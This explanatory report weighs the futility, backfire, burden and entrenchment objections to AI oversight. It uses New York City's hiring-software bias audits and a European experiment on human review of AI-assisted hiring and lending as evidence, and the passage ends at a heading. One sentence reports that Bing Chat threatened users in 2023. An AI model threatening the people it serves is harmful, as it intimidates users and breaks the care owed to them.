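# Is AI oversight futile, counterproductive or burdensome? The objections and the evidence

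## The objections to AI oversight and what would count as evidence

AI oversight means any duty or practice by which someone other than the AI system checks the system and can correct it. It includes audits, human review of decisions, incident reports, inspections and recalls. The duties fall on the companies that build a system or model, called developers, and the companies that use it on customers, applicants, patients or the public, called deployers. Opponents of more oversight raise objections that are much older than computing. They argue that the checks achieve nothing, make matters worse, cost more than they are worth, or protect the largest companies from their rivals.

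Oversight lets people see what an AI model did and change the result, as a bank loan shows. Suppose a bank buys a scoring model from a software company, and the model turns down a woman who wants $8,000 to replace her car. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires the bank to give her its reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, interpreted that duty as ruling out models too opaque to yield specific reasons. Both rules appear in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article by a legal scholar who is sceptical of most new technology law. If the bank's reason is a debt that she paid off years ago, she can contest it, and a loan officer can reopen the file and reverse the refusal. An auditor can carry out a bias audit, comparing refusal rates for men and women across thousands of files. A supervisor can make the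 bank repair the model or stop using it.

### Three old arguments against reform

The economist Albert Hirschman studied how people argue against reforms. His University of Michigan lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) examined the "perverse effect", and his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) added two more arguments, futility and jeopardy. Perversity is the claim that a reform worsens the problem it is meant to solve, as when critics say that welfare payments create poverty because people stop working. Futility is the claim that a reform will have no real effect, and Hirschman found it in the old argument that universal suffrage would not change who held power. Jeopardy is the claim that a reform, however desirable in itself, endangers something already won, such as liberty or economic growth.

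Hirschman distrusted all three arguments, mainly because people used them so routinely and in such different situations, but he did not claim that they were always false. The hostile Mises Review quotes his later admission that spotting one of these arguments in a debate does not by itself refute it.

In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2022) treated the three theses as claims that can be true and that researchers should test. He found some support for each in his own field of "nudges", which are reminders, labels and default settings that steer people without forcing them. Some nudges do nothing, some damage other values and a few backfire. He also noticed that people who call a measure futile seldom mean that it has no effect, and usually mean that the effect is small compared with the problem. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, so a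 measure that prevented 1,000 of those deaths would reduce the total by about 0.2%. At the $10 million that Sunstein assumes for each life saved, it would still be worth $10 billion a year.

Two of the four objections to AI oversight match Hirschman's categories directly. The futility objection is his futility thesis, and the backfire objection is his perversity thesis. The burden and entrenchment objections are both forms of his jeopardy thesis. The first is about the feared loss of money, time and innovation, and the second is about the feared loss of competition.

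The boundaries between these objections depend on how one describes a rule's purpose, so one has to name the intended outcome before judging an objection. As Sunstein points out, jeopardy starts to look like perversity once the goal is broad enough. If lawmakers want fairer hiring software, a gain for the biggest vendors is an unwanted side effect, but if they want to limit the power of large technology companies, the same gain means the rule has backfired.

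### How each objection would work

A rule can be futile in three ways. Companies may ignore it because enforcement is weak or because the wording lets them decide that it does not apply to them. They may also comply without changing their practices. For example, an employer subject to New York City's bias audits of hiring software could pay for the audit, publish the figures and keep using the same tool. Finally, companies may replace a tool that the legal definition covers with a similar one that it does not, so the same errors reach the same number of people.

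The backfire objection holds only if oversight makes things worse. This could happen through false assurance, if a certificate or the mere presence of a human reviewer leads people to rely on a system they would otherwise have doubted. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even with grounds to doubt it, would strengthen the effect. Oversight can also backfire by moving activity somewhere worse, for instance if users leave a supervised chatbot for an unsupervised one with weaker safeguards.

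Sunstein describes another variant, the "argument from distraction", in which a mild reform takes attention away from a stronger one. He is responding to two behavioural scientists, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who made this argument against nudges, and he thinks the evidence for it is extraordinarily weak. A mild reform may equally well lead to a stronger one.

The burden objection is mainly about overlapping duties. Dickinson argues that technology-specific laws raise compliance costs by adding new obligations to existing ones, often to ban what general law already bans. Suppose an audit would find 60 of every 100 faulty models and an incident-reporting duty would find 50, but the audit also finds 40 of those 50. Together they find 70, so a government that already requires audits gains only 10 discoveries for the full cost of the reporting duty. Judging each duty separately can also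 understate its value. If incident reports show auditors where to look, the two duties together may find more than the sum of what each finds alone. Dickinson cites work by the legal scholar Matthew Turk on financial regulation that makes both points. Assessing the burden therefore requires knowing what each duty adds to the others, not just how many there are.

Entrenchment begins with fixed compliance costs, the costs of obeying a rule that do not grow with a company's size. For example, a hypothetical yearly audit costs $200,000 for a company of any size.

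| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Audit cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Yearly profit at a 10% margin | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Share of profit that the audit takes | 100% | 0.1% |

The audit wipes out the small company's profit and barely affects the large one's. But this result assumes that the whole cost is fixed. If there is also a variable cost of 1% of revenue, for checks that grow with the number of customers, the small company pays 11% of its revenue and the large one pays about 1%. The small company's share is then about 11 times as large, instead of 1,000 times. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, which gives them the advantage instead.

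This has happened with other regulations. Dickinson reports that after Mississippi required social-media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. The Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, relays the economist Sam Peltzman's view that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to exit because the reforms imposed high financial and administrative costs. Peltzman argues that a rule may be good for safety on balance and still reduce competition.

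The other half of the entrenchment objection is regulatory capture, the shaping of a rule or a regulator to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler made the classic statement of the idea in 1971, writing that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". ProMarket (2021), an online publication on economics and politics, traces his reasoning to Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, in which small groups organise more easily than large ones. If a rule moves $50 million a year from ten million customers to five companies, each customer loses $5 and has little reason to write to a legislator, while each company gains $10 million and has a strong reason to hire a lobbyist. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's summary of Stigler, companies want such rules partly to keep out potential competitors.

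Stigler's claim that capture happens "as a rule" is too strong, and a critical article in ProMarket lists it first among five weaknesses in his paper. Theory shows why capture can happen, but whether it did happen has to be established for each law. Companies' lobbying positions are poor evidence of capture. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United States Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential, and that within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Someone who believes in capture could read the first position as an attempt to shut out rivals and the second as an attempt to escape the rule. Sunstein warns against inferring that a reform is good because companies dislike it, or bad because they like it.

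### Useless or harmful, but not both

Opponents often argue that oversight is futile and also that it backfires, but the two objections cannot both be true of a single rule and a single outcome. A rule is futile if the amount of harm is about the same as it would have been without the rule. It backfires if harm is clearly higher, and succeeds if harm is lower. Hirschman held that the two theses contradict each other, though a reviewer in Chronicles did not find the argument entirely convincing.

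The reviewer's hesitation is partly justified, because one mechanism can make a rule either futile or counterproductive. Critics of seat-belt laws argued that drivers who feel safer drive more dangerously. If belts save 100 lives and the riskier driving causes 40 deaths, the law works less well than hoped. If the riskier driving causes 100 deaths, the law is futile, and if it causes 130, the law has backfired. People now call this offset the Peltzman effect and usually cite it as an example of a rule backfiring, but Sunstein notes that Peltzman found futility in 1975. An objector may also hold that a rule is futile for one outcome and harmful for another, or that it helps some groups and hurts others, so the average effect is near zero. Those positions are consistent, but they need separate evidence for each outcome or group, and "it will be useless or worse" leaves out the possibility that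 the rule works.

### Restraint and the burden of proof

Dickinson makes the strongest recent case for less oversight. Much of his article defends existing law. Negligence, product liability, fraud and consumer protection apply to any technology, and courts can extend them to new facts case by case. If a self-driving car swerves and no one can find out why, a court can presume carelessness and make the defendant disprove it, as courts have done since a nineteenth-century case in which a barrel fell on a pedestrian.

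New statutes, on the other hand, require knowledge that legislators do not have, Dickinson argues. He relies on Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem", the idea that the facts needed to write a good rule are scattered among millions of people, and that many become known only when someone has to make a choice. He observes that after decades of research, experts still disagree on whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, and he sees little hope of wise rules for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) while that disagreement persists. He also cites the risks of capture and selective enforcement, and the difficulty of repealing a rule that has outlived its purpose.

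Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at hackers and later extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. For years prosecutors and employers could argue that breaking a workplace computer policy was a federal offence, until the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021. The example illustrates the danger of statutes that stay in force after circumstances change, but it supports his remedy less well. He recommends broad standards over detailed rules, and the Act's broad wording is what caused the harm.

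Dickinson writes that "the lesson is not that regulation is futile", and he grants that California's 2018 privacy law expanded people's rights even though industry lobbyists helped to shape it. The weakest point in his case is that courts act only when someone sues. The woman who was refused a loan can't tell whether she has a claim unless she knows why the bank refused her, and requiring the bank to give reasons is itself a form of oversight.

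Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policy needs evidence, but they object to setting the standard of proof so high that nobody can act until the harm is plain. Companies hold most of the relevant facts and have little reason to release them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. If lawmakers want evidence before they require disclosure, but can get that evidence only through disclosure, waiting for proof leads to inaction.

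Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a system, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, while process regulation governs how they go about it, as a nutrition label does. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process regulation. They list fifteen process measures, including outside risk assessments, monitoring reports after release and incident reports. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a full requirement to report incidents, and none fully required outside risk assessments.

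Suppose a duty costs $50 million a year and has a 5% chance of preventing a $2 billion disaster in that year. The expected benefit is $100 million, twice the cost, but a legislature that insists on proof will reject the duty. Dickinson would answer that the 5% and the $2 billion are guesses, and that legislators who write guesses into law make errors hard to undo. That objection is strongest against bans and weaker against a reporting duty, which may provide data to replace the guesses.

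Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering large models practically negligible, but they give no estimate of the cost. They also say that many of their measures may be trivial for developers who already plan similar steps, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to the most burdensome ones. That is a fair reply to the burden objection for those three companies, but it doesn't address the entrenchment objection, which concerns companies without such programmes. Limiting the duties to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would answer part of that objection. Casper and colleagues also draw a parallel with the tobacco industry, which likewise called for more research before action, but as Hirschman came to admit, a bad motive behind an argument does not make the argument wrong.

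### What each objection needs

All four objections are claims about what a rule changed, so testing them requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. A before-and-after comparison does not provide one. If complaints about hiring software in one city fall from 100 to 80 after an audit law, but also fall from 100 to 80 in similar cities without the law, the law probably did nothing. If complaints in the other cities instead rise from 100 to 120, the law's estimated effect is (80 − 100) − (120 − 100), or 40 fewer complaints. This method works only if complaints would have followed the same trend in all the cities without the law. Random assignment is better, but Sunstein concedes that it is not possible for national reforms, since "history is run only once".

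The measure also has to be an outcome. The number of audits that companies publish measures compliance, which can be high while nothing improves, or low while something does improve because companies quietly dropped their worst tools before an auditor arrived. Recorded incidents normally rise once companies have to report them, so a reader who treats the count as the amount of harm will wrongly conclude that the requirement backfired when only the reporting has improved.

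A null result alone does not show that a measure is futile. A study that can only detect effects of at least 5,000 lives a year would find "no significant effect" from Sunstein's measure, which saves 1,000. To show futility, an estimate must be precise enough to rule out any benefit that would justify the cost.

| Objection | Findings that would support it | Findings that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
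| Futility | A precise estimate of no change in the outcome against a comparison group | A small but real improvement that is worth its cost |
| Backfire | More harm than the comparison group, including harm that moved elsewhere | Harm that stayed level or fell, even if reported incidents rose |
| Burden | The added cost of this duty exceeds its added benefit, given the duties already in force | Cheap compliance, or faults that no existing duty would have caught |
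| Entrenchment | Small companies leave, or new ones stay away, more than in a comparable market without the rule | Stable entry and market shares, or exemptions that spare small companies |

Even strong evidence of burden or entrenchment is not enough to decide whether to keep a rule, because it must be weighed against the harm the rule prevents. Both sides of that comparison include things that never happened, such as the wrongful refusal that a bank corrected in time or the app that nobody built. Dickinson says no one knows whether the gains outweigh losses like the unbuilt app. Nobody can list the missing apps, but researchers can estimate how many there are by comparing the number of new apps with the number they would have expected without the rule, as economists have done for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

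## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City was the first government to make employers audit commercial hiring software for bias. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. News reports that summer said companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist. Later reports, cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), said that the law had largely failed and that everyone ignored it. This makes the law a strong example for people who argue that AI oversight is futile, so it matters exactly what failed.

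### What the law requires and what it leaves out

The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs based in the city. They must pay an independent auditor, with no financial stake in the company or the outcome, to check the tool every year for differences in its results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women and white men. They must post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for a different kind of assessment, but employers have to grant the request only where another law, such as disability law, requires it.

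Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is 365 days at the top rate, but the law does not say whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting. Job seekers cannot sue under the law.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. If an audit shows that a tool advances white men at twice the rate of Black women, the employer complies by posting the figures, and the agency's guidance confirms that it may keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but Local Law 144 adds only a requirement to publish the figures. The duties fall only on employers, although most of them rent the software from vendors, because the city has no power over a software company in another state.

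The largest gap is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the agency's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. If two banks buy the same résumé-ranking software, a bank that interviews whoever ranks highest needs a yearly audit, but a second bank that gives the ranking the same weight as a recruiter's opinion and a writing test does not, even if the software marks down the same people at both. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by an organisation that took part in the Wright study, adds that outsiders could not easily find out if the second bank's managers in practice looked mainly at the ranking.

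Industry helped shape the rules. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on the 46 public comments on the last draft and on interviews with 17 auditors and other people working with the law. Vendors and hiring platforms had complained that the draft was too broad. Civil-society groups wanted the city to delete the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, and interviewees who knew the drafting process attributed this to lobbying by AI vendors and large employers. If this is regulatory capture, it differs from the kind Stigler described, because the industry weakened a rule it disliked rather than acquiring one that would keep out its rivals.

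### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and divides it by the highest group's rate. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, for men and 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, for women.

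A ratio of 0.8 is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses when it looks for job discrimination. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, and the EEOC would generally have treated that as evidence of adverse impact. That would not have proved the tool illegal, because an employer can defend a criterion that the job requires. A ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee that a tool is legal, either. Local Law 144 does not mention the four-fifths rule, but it requires auditors to calculate the ratio that the rule uses.

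Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which can hide large gaps among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women take an automated test, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The rates are 52% and 48%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.92, close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 35 of them are men, the interview rates are 7% and 3%, and the ratio is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues object to the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

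### Few audits, and no way to count violations

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits in October and November 2023. Acting as motivated job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers checked the students' findings, then wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. In total, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 12 (about 4%) had posted a notice.

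The researchers warn against concluding that 95% of employers are breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, may use one without knowing about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it chose not to publish. It may also send its notices by email, or have posted everything on a page that is hard to find. Some of these are violations and some aren't. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer had to have one. Compliance would be 100% if only 18 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

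The researchers found some hints about which explanation is right. Of the 26 employers that completed the follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit, which plainly violates the law. One employer took its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The company did not reply when the researchers asked why it had removed the report.

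The study's limits could skew its results in either direction. The students didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Companies that hire Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, and hiring tools may be more or less common for other jobs. The study also took place only four months after enforcement began. Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, until November 2024, and still found audits from only 31 organisations. These included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of that group use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the figures is only suggestive.

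The audits that did exist were of little use to applicants. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. None of the reports explained enough for a reader to decide whether to apply.

### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the audits they found, and only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues analysed a larger set of 116 audits, published in 44 reports, and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings differ less than they appear to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, one for each sex, race and combination of the two, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits. All the low ratios in the larger set came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

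Employers chose which of these audits to publish, so tools without a published audit may well be worse. The most serious problem with the published figures is missing demographic data. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left out some applicants for this reason. A few left out far more people than they counted.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what the ratio would be if the missing people had all belonged to one group and the tool had either rejected or advanced them all. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. In the table, the men's selection rate stays at 50% throughout.

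| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women who applied | Women advanced | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Half are women, and the tool rejected them | 125 | 45 | 36% | 0.72 |
| All are women, and the tool rejected them | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.60 |
| All are women, and the tool advanced them | 150 | 95 | 63% | 1.27 |

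If all the applicants who gave no details of their sex or race belonged to a single group, and the tool rejected them all, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. They concede that these applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share fell to 28%. That figure still assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group, so the true share is probably lower. The law does not require auditors to report how the tool treated the unknown applicants, but doing so could narrow the range.

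Other weaknesses are harder to excuse. The rules let auditors use invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result had nothing to do with the tool. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the legal formula. The law also lets employers pool their data with other customers of the same vendor. This should make audits cheaper for small employers, but it also lets a company post an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to share some underlying results.

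Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some vendors would not release data and that non-disclosure agreements blocked access. One described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half the national population is. Another said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that "would give stellar results".

### One problem or seventeen

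The agency was reluctant to enforce the law from the start. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga (2025), told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had been given no new resources for the law and had received few complaints. She described its approach as "education-first".

Six months later the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor of public bodies, published a review of the agency's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". His staff had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises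 Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. So the small number of complaints is weak evidence that job seekers had nothing to complain about.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated the agency's check of 32 companies with published audits. The companies' names came from the work of the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The agency had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the posting. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

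No one has tested these potential violations in a hearing, and the agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Both accounts also come from firms that profit when employers worry about enforcement. DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the Gerchick study. The accounts agree on the main numbers, though. The comparison probably makes the law look more effective than it is, because all 32 companies had published something, so it could not detect employers that ignored the law altogether.

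The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, bring in technical experts and monitor the yearly audits. It refused to investigate why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or commit to following up all 17 potential violations. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the agency no power to search for violations on its own, but the Comptroller found that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

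### Changes in 2026

The agency now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and is known for aggressive enforcement. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money, more staff and more technical capacity, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The law firm counts automated decisions among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, and advises companies to list their hiring tools now. The added capacity answers Mayuga's complaint about resources, but it is for the whole agency and does not show that anyone is reading hiring audits more carefully. Closing the gaps in the law's scope would take action by the Council or changes to the rules.

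In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning a discriminatory result without proof of intent. But in December 2025 New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law. State courts already accepted such claims, but National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* predicts that more people may now bring them. An employer with a low impact ratio is therefore less likely to face a federal case, though possibly more likely to be sued by an applicant.

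### What failed

None of these researchers measured whether the law changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues write that it is impossible to know whether discrimination has gone down, gone up or become harder to track. A proper test would compare how similar applicants fared at covered employers in New York and at similar employers elsewhere, before and after July 2023. But null compliance means researchers can't identify the covered employers. They could compare all employers in the city with those outside it, but averaging across all of them would probably hide a real effect among a few dozen companies.

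These studies also did not measure what the law costs employers. If only a few dozen companies pay for audits, the total may be small, even if some of them pay a lot. The total also includes the fees of lawyers who advise that a tool falls outside the law. This case therefore neither supports nor refutes the burden and entrenchment objections.

The evidence does show that the law's main mechanism hardly worked. Its drafters expected applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push companies towards fairer tools. But applicants mostly could not find or understand the audits. The futility objection is right on this point, though the mechanism fell short mostly because of choices that the city could have made differently.

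An employer with a low impact ratio may save money by not publishing it. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that had rejected older applicants. If the employer thinks publishing adds a 5% risk of a claim of that size, the expected cost is $18,250. A 1% chance of the maximum city fine for not publishing has an expected cost of only $5,475. These probabilities are invented, but when three-quarters of test complaints are misrouted, the real chance of a fine cannot be high. If that chance were 10%, the expected fine would be $54,750 and publishing would be cheaper. The city could also make publishing less risky with a safe harbour that protects employers from liability for what they disclose.

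The law's scope is easier to fix, at least in theory. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and that employers file their audits in one public database. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio. A minimum would give the audits consequences, but it would also give employers another reason to declare themselves exempt if they could still do so.

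Missing demographic data and vendors' secrecy would hinder bias audits under almost any law. No regulator can make applicants state their race, for example. Even so, the audits seem to have found problems. More than half of the published ones contained a ratio that would concern the EEOC, although employers had a strong incentive to publish only favorable results. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients went through something like the stages of grief, from denying the result to accepting it, and that the audits ensured that companies had a single document about their AI system. Auditors have an interest in presenting audits as valuable, so this account deserves some skepticism. Better evidence on whether auditing can work has to come from places where the incentives were different, such as the Indian state of Gujarat, where an experiment changed how factories' pollution auditors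 were chosen and paid.

A weak audit can also do harm if people believe it. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not show how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data was missing. This is the false assurance that critics predict in the backfire objection, but nobody has shown that it led an employer to keep a tool it would otherwise have dropped.

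At least one company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to have an effect by making employers consider whether they need the software. Whether applicants benefit depends on the recruiters who replace it, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human reviewers.

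## Human review of algorithmic decisions

An employer in New York can avoid the city's bias audit if a person weighs the software's ranking against other evidence. The exemption rests on an assumption found in many other laws, that an algorithm does less harm when a person checks its output and can overrule it. Such review, known as keeping a "human in the loop", is one of the most popular forms of AI oversight. Critics say that it achieves nothing and that it makes things worse.

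### What the rules ask for

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when people consent, but in most of these cases they can still demand that a human reconsider the decision. Suppose a bank in Berlin used software alone to refuse a woman a car loan. A human reviewer might notice that her income had fallen only because she was on parental benefits, or that she owned a flat that could secure the loan. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, gives both as examples of what lending software can overlook.

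Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to build high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and lending, so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effects. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, say that Article 14 still needs translating into practical steps.

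In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 human oversight policies from around the world that are relevant to government algorithms and sorted them by what they ask for. They include laws, official guidance and the manuals of two disputed American scoring tools.

| What the policy asks for | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
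|---|---|---|---|
| No decision by software alone | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | A token human step is enough to escape the rule |
| A person keeps discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a human make the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and the usual aids do not work |

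Regulators have tried to close the loophole in the first row. Britain's data protection regulator says that a decision does not escape Article 22 merely because someone "rubber-stamped" it. That helps only if an outsider can tell whether the review was real.

### Green's two claims

Green argues that people cannot do the checking these policies require. Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, which persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. London police officers who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result can lead people to trust its recommendation more even when it is wrong. American judges tend to err the other way, often overruling risk scores, typically to detain defendants whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher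 on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Spotting an algorithm's mistakes is also difficult. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. Green describes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse.

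This is a futility objection. Green also argues that human review backfires, because policymakers who believe in it approve faulty systems that they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the official using the system takes the blame instead of the managers and vendors who chose it.

Testing these claims requires different comparisons, which are easy to confuse. If an agency would otherwise let software decide alone, a review rule adds a person, and review is futile if the person and the software together do no better than the software alone. If the agency would otherwise have left the decision to its staff, the promise of review allows it to introduce the software, and review backfires if the staff do worse with the software than without it.

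### The Commission's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested human review with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They measured effort by giving each applicant five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. They measured trustworthiness by lending each applicant a small amount of money, tripling it and letting the applicant decide how much to pay back.

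They then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. Leaving those two out cut accuracy from about 92% to 85%. Both figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

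In the summer of 2023, the professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Hiring staff picked whom to employ, and bankers picked whom to lend to. 460 professionals had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic of each applicant, and an overall grade. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done. They told those with an AI which version they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

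The professionals mostly disregarded the AI's grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

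This weak influence still changed the pattern of discrimination. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. That bias disappeared among users of the fair AI and became a bias against women among users of the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences for certain types of applicant influenced their choices equally in all three groups. This eases the worry that prejudiced reviewers would use a fair AI's grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

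Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human review may not prevent discrimination. They found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and a way to learn whether their decisions had been right.

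The experiment measured the effect of adding AI to human decisions. A person made the choice in every group, so it did not measure the effect of adding human review to an AI that would otherwise decide alone. Because the generic AI strongly favoured men and the professionals seldom followed it, they probably discriminated against women less than the AI would have done by itself. If so, review reduced the bias without removing it, and the futility objection fails when reviewed decisions are compared with the AI's own. The experiment gives more support to the backfire objection, because professionals with the generic AI discriminated against women and professionals without AI did not. The stakes were small, though, as the professionals earned about €4 to €6 each and nobody lost a real job or loan.

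### Worse than the better of the two

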